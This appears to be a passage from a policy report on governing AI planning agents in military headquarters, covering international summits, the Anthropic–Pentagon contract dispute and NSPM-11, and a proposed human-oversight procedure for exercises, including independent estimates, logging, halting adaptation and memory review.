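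| REAIM summits (since 2023) | Pledges by the states that endorse them | Cover military AI generally, including decision support |

Support for the REAIM process, a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, has weakened. About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed its "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in 2024. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries attending the next summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, signed the declaration. The United States and China, which spend the most on military AI, did not sign. The declaration may still shape practice in NATO headquarters, where many of the signatories work together.

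At the UN, governments meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have worked on possible rules for lethal autonomous weapons, with a mandate that ran to 2026. Even a treaty would probably not cover wargaming and supply tools, because the talks are about weapons. A separate General Assembly track on military AI is broad enough to include those tools, but it has produced only discussions and non-binding resolutions. Most of the binding limits on a planning agent therefore come from the armed force that uses it, and Britain's policy is the clearest example of one that covers such an agent.

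### Who sets the limits on use

A supplier can also try to set limits through its contract, as Anthropic did in its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused to let a company restrict uses that the department considered lawful.

The government argues that voters can remove an administration but not a company's managers, and that a commander can't depend on a tool its maker might disable during an operation. NSPM-11 made this position policy. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, degrade or materially modify a system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that show a repeated pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum, although they can grant exceptions for up to a year. Many people saw that rule as a response to the dispute, according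 to the introduction to the assessment by Nguyen and Horowitz.

Legislation would be a better way to set limits on military AI than supplier contracts, since it would apply to every supplier and Congress would have to debate it in public. A contract binds only its parties, and the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers. Its terms are also only as clear as their definitions, and people disagree about what a ban on "fully autonomous weapons" would cover. The case for supplier limits is that the developer knows its model's weaknesses best, and that a contract may be the only outside constraint where there are few public rules.

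Neither of Anthropic's two limits concerned supply plans or wargames. Whichever side had the better argument, the memorandum's rule that a supplier can't materially change a model without approval is useful for this work, because it makes an exercise less likely to receive a new version unannounced. This helps only if whoever gives the approval tells the headquarters. The rule also doesn't prevent changes that come from an agent's own notes.

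### A procedure for a headquarters

The main proposals for better oversight can be combined into a procedure that starts before the exercise and ends after it, which the Arden headquarters could follow. Some steps have much better evidence than others, and most of the evidence comes from outside the armed forces.

Before the exercise, the commander names one officer as responsible for the system, with a deputy for each shift. This officer knows which version is running, keeps the register of tested claims and their expiry dates, and can take the system offline without asking permission. Without the time and authority to act, the officer would mainly be someone to blame. The commander remains responsible for the decisions. Richard and colleagues recommend assigning an owner to uncertainty that testing cannot remove, and British policy already uses named senior officers, although at a much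 higher level than a single exercise. The closest experimental support is the study of AI teams by Srinivasan and colleagues, in which the most reliable remedy was making one agent responsible for overall safety. Because the study tested software agents, its result is at best suggestive for human officers.

At the start of each planning cycle, two officers write down their own estimates before seeing the agent's. Ten minutes is enough to record the number of trucks, the preferred route and the greatest risk. Suppose they write 14 trucks because two usually break down, and the agent proposes 12. The difference leads them to ask about breakdowns, which they might not have done if they had seen the agent's figure first.

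Two studies support having officers work out their own answer before they see the AI's. In 1994 Charles Layton, Philip Smith and Elaine McCoy studied airline pilots who were replanning flights around bad weather. Pilots whose software suggested a poor route at the outset were more likely to choose it than pilots who had to explore routes themselves. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested several designs that made people think before accepting an AI's advice, including one that asked for their own answer first. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so busy officers may skip this step unless the commander insists on it. The participants were choosing healthier ingredients for meals, a task very different from military planning.

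The agent then shows its plan with the source, age and certainty of each fact the plan depends on, using the same labels as its saved notes. Research on explanations suggests giving people something they can check rather than a longer argument. Too many labels would make checking harder, so the display should focus on facts that would change the plan if they were wrong.

If errors rise past an agreed limit, the responsible officer halts adaptation. Retraining stops, staff connect no new tools and the agent saves no new conclusions, but stock and position reports keep arriving. Brom and Weigang's results support giving the officer this power but not always using it, since scheduled retraining did harm in one of their three conditions and freezing the model worked badly in the other two. The officer needs to practise the halt beforehand, including at night, when the engineers who know how to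 do it may be asleep.

Throughout the exercise, the system logs its version, inputs, notes and advice. It also logs what the officer decided, why, how long the decision took and what happened next. These records help reviewers trace errors. Auditors of the US Army's spare-parts forecasts could not find the causes of the errors without the old records. Review times also show when officers approve plans without reading them, even if the policy requires them to, as when they approve 1,000-word plans after eight seconds. A full log gathers Blue's plans and weaknesses in one place, so it needs at least as much protection as the most sensitive record in it.

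Once a week, the staff plan a full cycle without the AI. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite research linking heavy reliance on AI tools with lower scores for critical thinking, although a correlation can't show which causes which. Stronger evidence comes from a study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of Polish doctors who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before AI arrived, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes may explain some of the fall. Practice without AI also shows whether the headquarters still has enough planners to manage when the software fails.

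After the exercise, a review team decides which lessons can enter real plans. For each lesson, the team checks whether it came from a fixed rule, a simulator, a human umpire or a language model, and whether it holds up in a rerun with a different Red. For example, a conclusion that convoys should avoid the eastern road should stay out of real plans if it rests on one agent's guess about one radio signal. Epstein's study supports this review, because one of the published findings he examined changed whenever an AI judge redid its rulings.

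The same review has to cover the agent's memory. If staff copy an agent from an exercise into a real headquarters with its notes intact, it may plan as though destroyed trucks return the next morning. The safest default is to start the operational system with no notes and add only those the team has approved.

### Whether review costs too much time

The main objection to such oversight is that it sacrifices the speed for which armed forces buy these systems. An enemy who decides faster can act before a carefully reviewed plan is ready, and a late plan, like a bad one, can lead to deaths. Hegseth takes this view in his January memorandum, where he treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfectly aligned models.

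Human review can take too long to be useful in combat. A ten-minute review is useless if shells will land in two minutes. In such cases, commanders can rely on limits and responses they approved beforehand, as they already do for units that lose radio contact.

Planning often allows more time for review. If a staff needs six hours to write a supply plan and software needs ten minutes, adding an hour of human review brings the total to 70 minutes, which is still about five times as fast. US air planning runs on a 72-hour cycle, so faster software would leave time for people to check its work. Even in DASH-3, where human crews took about 19 minutes and the best tool took about one, using the tool and then reviewing its output for five minutes would be about three times as fast as using a crew alone.

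Human review works only if the software produces no more plans than people can read. An officer who needs six minutes per plan can review ten an hour. If the software sends 12 an hour, 20 plans will be waiting after ten hours, and a new one will wait two hours for review. The officer will be under pressure to skim long before then. Limiting the software to ten plans an hour would lose little, since nobody could use the other two properly.

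Review time can also depend on the stakes. Rerouting trucks that have not left yet is easy to reverse, so a rule check with occasional human spot checks may be enough. Committing the last reserve of bridging equipment warrants independent estimates and a full review, even if this takes an hour.

Saving time with software is easier than keeping that time for human review. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that leaders who see how fast the software works may underestimate how long judgement still takes. They also argue that faster processes rarely improve operations much unless headquarters adapt their decision roles, checks and oversight. A commander can protect review by fixing its length in the exercise timetable before anyone sees how quickly the software produces plans.
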